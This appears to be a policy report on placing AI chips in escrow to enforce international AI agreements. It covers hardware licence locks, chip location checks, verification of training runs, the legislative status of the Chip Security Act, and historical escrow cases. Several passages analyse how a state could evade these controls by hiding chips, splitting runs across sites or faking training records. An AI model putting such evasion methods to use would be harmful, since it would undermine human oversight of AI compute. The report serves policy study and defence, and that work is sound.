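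Requiring more signatures makes it less likely that a licence is issued when it should be refused, but more likely that one is blocked when it should be approved. The illustrative figures below assume that each of the five holders, independently of the others, is available 95% of the time, has a 10% chance of being corrupted into approving a licence it should refuse, and has a 10% chance of refusing one it should approve.

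| Signatures required | Enough holders are available | Improper approval | Improper refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 77% | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| Any four | 98% | 0.00046 | 0.08 |
| Any three | 99.9% | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |

For the first row, availability is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ and the chance of improper approval is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. Under the three-signature rule, improper approval requires at least three corrupt holders:

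$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

So relaxing the rule from five signatures to three makes improper approval more than 800 times as likely.

Outages are a weaker argument against unanimity if a licence lasts a week and the chip can request a new one every day. The five-signature rule then fails only if at least one holder is unavailable on each of seven days, which has a probability of about $0.23^7$, or 0.00003, if one day's outages don't affect the next. Deliberate refusal is harder to deal with, because unanimity gives each holder a veto over another country's data centres, and a holder that wants the chips off will keep refusing.

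The assumption most likely to fail is that the holders are independent. Suppose three of the five holders are close allies who always act together, and there is a 10% chance that something corrupts all three. Under the three-signature rule, the chance of improper approval rises from 0.86% to 10%, so having five holders may give little more protection than having one.

### New locks, old chips

Locks built into chips would take years to have much effect. Petrie notes that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones. He cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months, a quarter after twenty and an eighth after thirty. The amount of unlocked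 compute would not fall, though, unless owners retired their old chips.

There are two faster routes. One is a firmware lock that uses the security hardware already on chips. Petrie proposed this in earlier work as the quickest option, but a skilled attacker would have fewer barriers to defeat. The other is to fit guarantee processors to chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could do this, or that the devices could be added as chips are shipped to data centres. But inspectors can retrofit only the chips they know about.

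### Backdoors and abuse

A lock that outsiders control may also let them spy on the chips' owner. The Clipper chip, a US government scheme of the 1990s for holding the keys to encrypted phone calls, raised the same suspicion. Petrie estimates that licence requests would take about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data. If each chip sent that much once a day, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send a gigabyte a day out of buildings that may otherwise have no outside connection. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so the owner couldn't tell from the messages alone whether they contained stolen code.

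Petrie and colleagues would answer this by making the guarantee processor's design fully open source and letting all parties monitor its supply chain. Their tamper response would be a separate circuit that nobody could trigger remotely. For the embedded blocks, Petrie recommends auditing the design and then dismantling a random sample of finished chips. The sample need not be large. If 1% of chips were altered, dismantling 300 at random would turn up at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, provided the inspectors recognised the alteration.

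Anyone who stole the private keys could unlock every chip, and an enemy who destroyed all the copies could disable every chip permanently. Petrie proposes multiple signatures, different keys for different batches of chips, and encrypted backups in several countries. These measures help against theft and sabotage, but they would not stop legitimate key holders from agreeing to withhold licences for political advantage. Petrie and colleagues mention a more promising safeguard against this, irrevocable permission for a baseline of workloads. Hospitals could then stay online while a government's large training runs stopped, though the exemption would also shrink the deposit.

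### What Congress and Nvidia have done

Petrie and colleagues expect demand for better model protection and US export controls to drive much of the early development of their devices. Political attention has shifted to export controls. Smugglers buy advanced American chips through companies in third countries and ship them to China, and the Chip Security Act is meant to detect this. It would help the US government find chips, but not stop them from running.

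As first drafted, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location checks on the chips it covers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version 42–0 in March 2026. That version would not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department would need about ten more staff to run the scheme, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

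One of the sponsors, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the department choose among inspections, written assurances from reliable companies and electronic location checks. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or physical changes to hardware. Regulators would also have to study ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, and that study might eventually bring licensing back into the discussion.

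An electronic location check relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Malaysia receives the reply within four milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network could also have caused the delay.

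The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip makers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, has since said Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

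Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. It estimates where the chips are from hardware data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

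The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the final defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it had done every year for half a century. The Trump administration had not endorsed the measure as of November, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

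Even if the act becomes law, it may do little to prepare for an escrow in which the United States is the depositor. Huizenga's June text excludes chips inside the United States, which are the ones an American government would have to place in escrow.

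## Detecting a breach, and the compute left outside

A custodian would need to know much more than where exported chips have gone. How much more depends on what the state has promised. If it has promised not to attack anyone, much of the evidence of a breach would be easy to see, but checking a promise not to train models above a certain size requires someone to find out what thousands of chips in closed buildings have been computing. In both cases, if the deposit is a fixed share of a country's compute, the custodian also needs an accurate count of the total.

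By hiding a modest share of its chips, a state can make such a deposit too small to deter cheating. In the first row of the earlier table, a state with $500 billion of compute could expect to lose $120 billion by cheating and to gain $100 billion. Suppose it hides a quarter of its chips and deposits 30% of the rest. The deposit is then worth $112.5 billion, and at the same 80% chance of forfeiture the expected loss falls to $90 billion, which is less than the $100 billion gain.

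### Two tasks for inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared uses of compute follow the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. The first task covers false declarations and honest declarations of uses that the agreement forbids. The second covers undeclared work in data centres that the inspectors know about and in ones they don't. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which excludes small users.

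A cheat will choose whichever of these four routes is least likely to be detected, so a scheme is only about as good as its worst check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time, a cheat would hide a data centre and face a 40% chance of being caught. The chance of forfeiture, $q$, could then be no higher than 0.4, because a custodian can't punish a breach that nobody has noticed. In the second row of the earlier table, $q$ was 0.4 and the deposit failed to deter.

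A party could also cheat by combining routes and staying just under the limit on each. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for example by setting each limit at half the size of the violation the agreement aims to stop.

### Checking what a known data centre did

Inspectors can start by checking the owner's report of how many AI chips it has at each site. They confirm that a random sample of the chips is there, and cameras show whether any are removed between visits.

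A count reveals nothing about what the chips computed. For that, the operator can commit to a record of its work in advance, so that it can't rewrite the record later. A check on a training run might go as follows:

1. During training, the operator saves snapshots of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code that it used between them.
2. It gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each file, like those used in remote attestation, which commits it to the contents without revealing them.
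3. Afterwards, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
4. The operator brings the files for those intervals to a neutral facility, which checks them against the fingerprints.
5. The facility repeats the training from one snapshot and checks that it arrives at roughly the next.

If an operator had faked 1% of its intervals, a random sample of 300 would probably expose it, as with the dismantled chips in the previous section. But an operator might construct data and code that make a run it never carried out appear to reproduce. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the open research problems. Both sides also have to trust the facility. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers while the operator controls what leaves the room, so little more than a verdict gets out.

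Even a complete and accurate record of the declared jobs doesn't show whether the chips did anything else, so inspectors must also account for the remaining chip time. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs need 270,000, the operator must explain the other 30,000. It might say that some chips were idle or that a job ran slowly. Inspectors can check these explanations with power meters and other sensors, since a job that takes longer or uses more electricity than it should may be sharing its chips with a secret one. Network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips, could reveal more. But taps with access to all of this traffic would require new hardware beside the chips, and inspectors can't read encrypted traffic without the key.

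All such measurements have a margin of error, and for a large country even a small percentage error amounts to a lot of compute. If inspectors can't account for 1% of the work done by a million declared chips, the unexplained part equals the work of 10,000 chips running full time.

A cruder option is to restrict what the chips can do. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while chips that answer users' questions mostly need to send text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. The group could serve users but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to code.

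### Finding the sites nobody declared

Large data centres are harder to hide than small ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The earlier *Mechanisms to Verify* report, which also comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and shares an author, was more pessimistic, suggesting that searching for secret data centres might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

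Following the chips is more reliable than searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory to the data centre and eventually to their destruction. Chips sold before tracking begins would be harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They think intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the lower estimate, but the smuggled chips may be spread over many places.

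People who work on a secret project may reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these figures don't include everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage could begin sooner than most technical checks. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, which could do more as AI takes over engineering work. Harack and colleagues therefore consider evidence from personnel a useful parallel check, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

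### What works now and what needs years

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and chip counts | Declared chips are where their owner says | Now, if the host admits inspectors |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Potentially any kind of breach | Now, with uncertain reliability |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Probably soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
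| Committed records and re-running | A declared job happened as described | Needs a trusted facility and better tests for fakes |
| Power sensors and network taps | Known chips did no large undeclared job | Devices perhaps within months, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Secure processors added beside existing chips | Where the chips are, and possibly what they run | One to two years to develop, and about another to produce and fit |
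| New security features inside chips | The same, with a more direct view of the work | Several years |

The two main surveys seem to disagree about how ready states are to verify AI agreements. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify* concludes that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed the agreements very soon, although it says that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research.

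Most of the difference between the two surveys comes from how much intrusion they allow. The MIRI report assumes strong political will and would let inspectors into the building when the technology falls short. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI chips for secret work, so they look for checks that would protect those secrets. Two governments that were badly frightened of AI might accept inspectors, but rivals whose relations resemble those between the US and China today would more likely insist on checks that protect their secrets.

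The development time in these estimates also shrinks only if someone does the work. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough to resist covert tampering by capable states would take two to five years to develop. Writing more than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought development would still take the full two to five years.

An escrow also needs a way to respond to evidence that is suspicious but inconclusive. Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses, including requests for clarification, focused investigations, temporary pauses and partial penalties. Licence keys fit this approach well because the holders could stop signing for just one site, or for just a fortnight.

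The contract could also avoid some hard judgements by making obstruction a breach. A custodian can easily establish that guards turned inspectors away, even if it struggles to establish what the chips in the building did last month. Nuclear inspectors can already presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose that a state has promised not to train any model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and that each H100 performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. A run of that size then needs

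$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With 10,000 undeclared chips, whether in a secret building or in the unexplained 1% of a million declared ones, the run would take about 290 days. (Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and busier chips, which would reduce this to 117 days.) During those months an employee might talk or an inspector might notice something.

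Better algorithms shorten the wait because they reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After one year at that rate, the hidden chips could match the original model in under 100 days. The twofold and fivefold rates below show how much the wait depends on this estimate, and are not forecasts.

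| Yearly fall in operations needed | Days at the start | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 290 | 145 | 72 |
| Threefold | 290 | 96 | 32 |
| Fivefold | 290 | 58 | 12 |

A cheat willing to wait could use the gain to hide fewer chips instead. At the threefold annual rate, a 290-day run that needs 10,000 chips at the start would need only about 1,100 if it began two years later. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, intelligence agencies could probably find the larger site but might miss the smaller one.

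Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals almost two years of average progress. Another such jump would shorten the 290 days to about 40, perhaps with little warning to the inspectors.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues respond to this leakage by leaving very little compute unmonitored. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Their draft treaty puts a coalition led by the United States and China in charge of three limits:

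- Nobody may train a new model with more than $10^{24}$ operations.
- Training with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody may use more than $10^{23}$ operations to train an existing model further.

Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centres can stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site, but they would still own them and could use them remotely. Each country must update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

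The limit of 16 follows from a comparison of how quickly a hidden cluster could train a model with how easily anyone could find it:

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Days to $10^{22}$ operations | Days to $10^{24}$ operations | Difficulty of finding them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 12 | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 | Becoming quite difficult |
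| 16 | 7.3 | 731 | Challenging |

A stricter training limit means that inspectors have to find smaller clusters. A hundred hidden chips would need about 32 years for a run of $10^{26}$ operations, but they could break the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ in four months. Scher and colleagues accept the harder search because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because a low limit leaves room for algorithms to improve. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the draft's limit by mid-2025.

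Even so, if training efficiency tripled in a year, 16 chips could do in about eight months what now takes them two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Such a rule would make a poor release condition for an escrow because, while a custodian can count chips, deciding whether a mathematical idea brings superintelligence closer takes expert judgement, and the experts may disagree.

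The draft contains something close to its own escrow, because it requires chips to be off if inspectors can't establish that they are doing permitted work. The monitoring methods may include a remote switch that lets the treaty's Executive Council disable the chips. But the council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it takes positive decisions by consensus. Disabling American chips would therefore apparently need American consent, so $q$ would fall back to whatever the accused government chooses.

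### Whether compute is becoming a weaker lever

Control of chips may matter less as algorithms become more efficient. Baker and colleagues largely accept this. They doubt that any scheme can keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely, and would use verification to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences against what will later spread. Harack and colleagues argue that AI still has to run on hardware, however good the algorithms become. They assume rapid algorithmic progress when testing their proposals, which requires monitoring small data centres as well as large ones.

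How better algorithms affect escrow depends on what the deposit is for. If it is meant to keep a state from building a certain model, better algorithms steadily weaken the arrangement, because the chips left outside can do more. If it is meant as a penalty, the damage is less direct. A state that loses 30% of its compute still loses 30% of what it could do with the new algorithms, but the penalty weakens when the remaining 70% is enough for everything the state badly wants.

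A project could also avoid notice by dividing a training run among several inconspicuous sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Harack and colleagues assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency. Tracking chips from the factory helps because it can show that chips are missing however many sites they are spread across, and more sites usually mean more people who might disclose the project. Neither defence is complete. If developers learned to train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, Baker and colleagues expect that checks built around AI chips would fail, leaving only those based on personnel and intelligence gathering.

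The shift towards spending more compute on running models is arguably harder to address. Some models give better answers when they compute for longer after training, and a limit on training doesn't restrict this. Slow links don't prevent it either, because they are designed to allow it. Scher and colleagues say that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is being used for forbidden work. They thought this tolerable because models in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much on their own. Later progress could easily overturn that judgement.

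On the other hand, running models for millions of users, or as a large workforce of automated researchers, takes many chips, so a custodian that can withhold most of a country's compute can still limit the scale at which that country runs its models. This would not prevent small-scale uses, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge may also be dangerous.

### Cloud providers as record keepers and enforcers

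Within one country, the cloud companies that rent out AI chips could do much of the checking. They already know who their customers are and how many chips each has used for how long, and they commonly collect some high-level information about the work. From the bill alone, a provider could tell that a customer had used 2.9 million chip-days in a year, enough for the run of $10^{26}$ operations above. It could report the customer to a regulator and, if ordered to, close the account. This would be a quick way to enforce a company's promise to stop training, without new locks or foreign hosts.

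A customer could stay below a reporting limit by renting from three providers at once, so the regulator would have to combine the providers' records. Billing records also don't show whether compute was used for training or other work. A provider could apply what Baker and colleagues call sanity checks, such as asking why an AI company claims to have spent a billion dollars of compute on weather simulations.

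Baker and colleagues would also require providers to report violations, to help assign blame. A provider should notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an international inspector would. Suspicion falls on the customer if the provider reports the violation, and on both of them if it doesn't.

Rival states can rely much less on a provider's reports, because the provider's own government may order it to falsify the records. Baker and colleagues design their checks for a case in which chip makers, cloud companies and users all collude with the state. Even within one country, a provider might hesitate to cut off one of its largest customers, and a company such as Google, which rents out chips and also trains its own models on them, would have to report on itself.

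## What earlier escrow arrangements show

Nobody is known to have put AI chips in escrow, so evidence on how such a scheme might work must come from deposits of other things. The five cases below involve money, nuclear fuel, software and encryption keys. The two deposits of money are politically the closest to compute escrow because they involved hostile governments, while the encryption keys are the closest technically.

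### The account that paid American claims against Iran

The Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981 ended the hostage crisis at the US embassy in Tehran. The United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets, and American companies and individuals were suing Iran in US courts. The two governments agreed to end the lawsuits, release most of the money and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine arbitrators, and those six chose the other three. If they couldn't agree, an outside authority chose.

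Iran had to leave some money behind in case it lost. The terms appear in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000):

1. In August 1981 the United States transferred $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank. The bank put $1 billion into a "security account" and sent the rest to Iran.
2. The Dutch bank held the account, and Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent.
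3. When the tribunal ruled against Iran, the winner received payment from the account.
4. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly.
5. Once the tribunal's president certified that every award against Iran had been satisfied, Iran would get back whatever was left.

This arrangement worked as a way of paying claims. The U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal*, a web page from the 2000s, records that the tribunal had resolved almost all of about 4,700 private claims and awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion. Iran told the tribunal that the account had covered every award in full. The account started with $1 billion, so if Iran was right, at least $1.5 billion must have come from interest and new deposits.

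Iran refilled the account for years, but after several large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million on 5 November 1992, it did not restore the minimum. It argued that the remaining money was ample, since the two private claims still pending came to no more than $62 million before interest. It also blamed low oil prices, its war with Iraq and hostile acts by the United States.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected all of Iran's arguments in December 2000, more than seven years after the United States complained. The two governments could have agreed on a deposit that shrank as claims were settled, but they had chosen a fixed minimum. No one could know how much the remaining claims would cost without deciding them first. The tribunal expected Iran to comply with the ruling, so it did not order Iran to pay.

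Iran didn't comply. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal noted that Iran had "made no move" towards refilling the account and formally requested that it do so. The Tribunal added that it had no power to enforce its decisions. It also refused to suspend Iran's own claims against the United States while Iran still hadn't paid, since the Tribunal's job was to decide claims.

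So the custodian could pay out money it already had but couldn't obtain money it was owed. This matters for chips because a deposit of chips needs topping up much more often. If a state stopped adding to a 30% deposit while its compute doubled every ten months (the rate mentioned earlier for Nvidia's chips), the deposit would fall to 15% of the total in ten months, so a seven-year legal process would be too slow to help. A better contract would let the custodian respond to a missed top-up using what it already holds, perhaps by suspending the depositor's remote access to the chips in escrow.

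The accords also had an advantage that compute escrow would lack. Iran did not control the assets when it agreed to the deposit, and it had to leave some behind to recover the rest. A government asked to send its chips abroad already controls them and can refuse.

The security was also one-sided, as Iran complained, because no account guaranteed awards against the United States. In 2020 the tribunal ordered the US government to pay about $29 million and return certain property, including a violin. Mondaq reported in early 2026 that it was unclear how far the United States had complied.

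### Six billion dollars in Qatar

South Korea had bought Iranian oil but couldn't easily send the money to Iran. The law firm Katten says the funds were not frozen under US law. But foreign banks restricted Iran's access to money like this because they feared the United States would sanction them, according to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2023).

In September 2023 the United States and Iran agreed to exchange prisoners and move $6 billion from South Korea to a restricted account in Qatar. Five Americans went free. Iran could use the money to buy food, agricultural goods, medicine and medical devices. Katten notes, however, that neither the Iranian government nor Iranian companies could receive any of it directly. The US Treasury reviewed each proposed purchase.

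On 7 October, less than three weeks after the announcement, Hamas, a Palestinian armed group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. By 12 October the United States and Qatar had agreed to refuse Iran's requests, according to *U.S. and Qatar Deny Iran Access to $6 Billion From Prisoner Deal* (Crowley and Rappeport, 2023). Secretary of State Antony Blinken would not confirm the agreement, but he said that Iran had not spent any of the money and that the United States kept "the right to freeze" it (Al-Monitor, 2023).

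Iran's access was still in dispute three years later. The United States and Iran fought for months before a ceasefire in April 2026, and the Trump administration announced a memorandum of understanding with Iran on 10 June, according to Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*. The Jerusalem Post's *US, Qatar work to release billions to Iran for humanitarian goods* described a plan to open the account for much the same purchases as in 2023. Subash (2026) reported on 30 June, in *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar*, that Iran's president had since announced that the $6 billion would be released, but that US officials said no frozen assets had been released.

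By October the terms had changed, and Pakistan and Qatar were proposing that Iran get about $6 billion in return for admitting nuclear inspectors without notice, according to Weiss (2026), in *Qatar, Pakistan propose releasing $6 billion to Iran*. Both sides had reportedly given preliminary approval, but there was no final agreement. Gulf News' *'Buried the head of the snake'* reported that in late November the United States was adding sanctions while Qatar tried to revive the talks.

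In 2023 the published conditions covered what Iran could buy with the money. Three years later the mediators were offering similar sums in exchange for inspections. An American official might reasonably call this a success, because the money still provided leverage after circumstances changed. But a future depositor would notice that Iran couldn't undo its release of the prisoners, while the other side could cut off Iran's access to the money within weeks.

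If a state expects that it might lose its deposit even when it keeps its promise, the escrow is weaker, even if the custodian always punishes cheating. If the state thinks there is a 25% chance of losing the deposit when it complies, cheating raises that chance only from 25% to 100%. The deposit then deters cheating about as well as one that is a quarter smaller but always returned to a state that complies.

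The case also shows that the party holding an asset may not be the one that decides what happens to it. Qatar's banks had the money, but the United States could threaten any bank that released it. Similarly, a host country that depended on American technology or military protection might find it very hard to seize American chips, even if it had physical possession of them.

Delay would matter far more if the escrow held chips. Inflation has reduced what $6 billion can buy since September 2023, but most of its value remains. At the growth rate above, the world's stock of Nvidia computing power would have grown about fourteenfold in the 38 months to the end of November 2026. Chips locked away for that long would have lost most of their strategic importance before the dispute was settled.

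### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

A country whose nuclear power stations run on imported fuel may worry that a supplier will cut it off for political reasons. The country could build its own enrichment plant, but the same technology can make material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium so that countries have less need for their own plants.

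The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and it opened in October 2019 with the first delivery of uranium. IAEA (2019) announced the second and final delivery that December. The full stock is 90 tonnes, which the IAEA says is typically enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor or to refuel it three times. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gave $150 million. The IAEA originally expected this to pay for setting up the bank and running it for ten years, but The Times of Central Asia later gave an estimate of twenty years.

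The IAEA owns the uranium, while a Kazakh company stores it under Kazakhstan's safety laws. A state can ask for some only as a last resort, when its power station has lost its supply and the state has failed to find a replacement on the market, from another government or by any other means. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its civilian nuclear activities to inspection, and the IAEA must have no open concerns about its compliance. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria, and the board is to be kept informed (IAEA, 2017).

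No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. This may be because the bank discourages suppliers from cutting countries off, or only because no eligible country has run out of fuel. The bank shows that rival governments can agree to an international stockpile and rules for releasing it, but its custodian has not yet faced a contested request.

Choosing Kazakhstan as the host avoids the problem, described earlier for chips, of a host that wants the deposit for itself. Kazakhstan had little reason to seize the stock because it is home to the world's largest producer of natural uranium and had no working nuclear power station when the bank opened.

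The location still made deliveries dependent on other countries. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with China and Russia, and either country could make a delivery harder if it disliked the recipient. Chips used remotely have a similar weakness, because data has to leave the site through cables that a country along the route could cut.

The bank differs from compute escrow in one basic respect, because nobody placed the uranium there to guarantee a promise, so nobody loses anything by breaking one. It is more like a public reserve of compute for countries that can't get their own. Even as a reserve it is small, since the 30% deposit in the first row of the earlier table was worth $150 billion, a thousand times what donors gave for the bank.

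NucNet mentions two other schemes with IAEA approval, a Russian stockpile at Angarsk and a British guarantee of enrichment services. Both leave the asset or service with a supplier country. A buyer that feared Russia would get little reassurance from the Angarsk stockpile. This is the reason for having an international owner.

### Source code held for customers

Companies use escrow for software too. Suppose a hospital licenses a scheduling program from a small firm. The hospital gets a version its computers can run, but not the source code, the human-readable instructions programmers need to repair or change the program. If the firm goes bankrupt, the hospital may be stuck with a program that nobody can fix.

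A software firm can deposit its source code with an escrow company, which gives the code to a customer such as a hospital if the firm becomes insolvent or stops supporting the product. The contract usually lets the firm object to the release within a set period. If it does, the escrow company keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides. Since 1988 the US Bankruptcy Code has let a customer keep certain rights to licensed software after a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract, including rights under a related escrow agreement.

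The hospital may receive the files and still be unable to use them. The deposit might be out of date, lack a component the firm bought from someone else, or omit assembly steps that one engineer knew but never wrote down. Escrow companies therefore sell several levels of testing. The cheapest confirms that the files open and match a list. A fuller test builds the program from the deposit on a clean computer and compares the result with the version the customer uses.

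There is too little independent evidence to estimate what percentage of deposits would pass testing. Escrow companies report finding many incomplete deposits, but they sell the tests and see only deposits that a customer has paid to check. Those deposits could be worse than average if customers test when they are suspicious, or better if careful customers choose careful suppliers.

Chips need the same sort of test. A depositor could send worn-out or faulty chips, or leave out the networking equipment that lets thousands of them work together, and counting the chips would not reveal either problem. The custodian could instead run an agreed workload across the whole site at unpredictable times and compare the speed with that of a similar site elsewhere. To test licence keys, the custodian could withhold new licences from a random group of chips for an hour after their old ones expire and confirm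 that the chips stop.

Source-code escrow does little to punish a software firm, because the firm deposits a copy of its code and keeps using the original. The deposit mainly protects the customer. A deposit of chips can serve as a penalty because the depositor has no second copy. Source-code escrow better suits a different promise, such as an AI company's commitment to hand over a model's weights if it can no longer maintain the model safely.

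### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip that would encrypt phone calls while letting the police listen with legal authorisation. It used a secret encryption method designed by the National Security Agency. The escrow worked like this:

1. Each chip received a permanent key of its own during manufacture. The government split that key in two and gave one part to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to a division of the Treasury.
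2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation.
3. The chip used its permanent key to encrypt a copy of the temporary key. It sent this copy along with the call, together with its serial number and a short checksum.
4. Investigators with authority to listen could read the serial number, get both parts of the permanent key and use it to recover the temporary one.

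Neither part alone revealed anything about the key, so the split protected callers from a corrupt official in one agency. It protected them much less from the government, since both agencies belonged to the same executive branch. Licence keys held by close allies have the same weakness, as described earlier.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a way around the escrow in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. The receiving chip used the checksum to verify that the extra data was genuine. The checksum had only 16 bits, so a random string would pass about once in $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ attempts. A user could keep generating random strings until one passed. The receiving chip would then decrypt the message as usual, but investigators who intercepted it would find nonsense where the temporary key should have been. The search was too slow to be convenient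 for live calls but practical for messages such as email.

Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with equipment that used the system. It was in the procedure around the encryption, not in the encryption itself. His finding supports Petrie and colleagues' plan to publish the design of their guarantee processor. It is also a reason to let hostile experts test finished devices before any government relies on them.

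Lack of demand probably hurt Clipper more than the flaw did. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed it, and foreign customers had reason to avoid a phone whose calls American agencies could decrypt. The standard was voluntary, and anyone who wanted private communication could use encryption software without escrow, some of it free. Few people outside government bought the devices, and by 1996 officials had turned to other proposals for access to keys.

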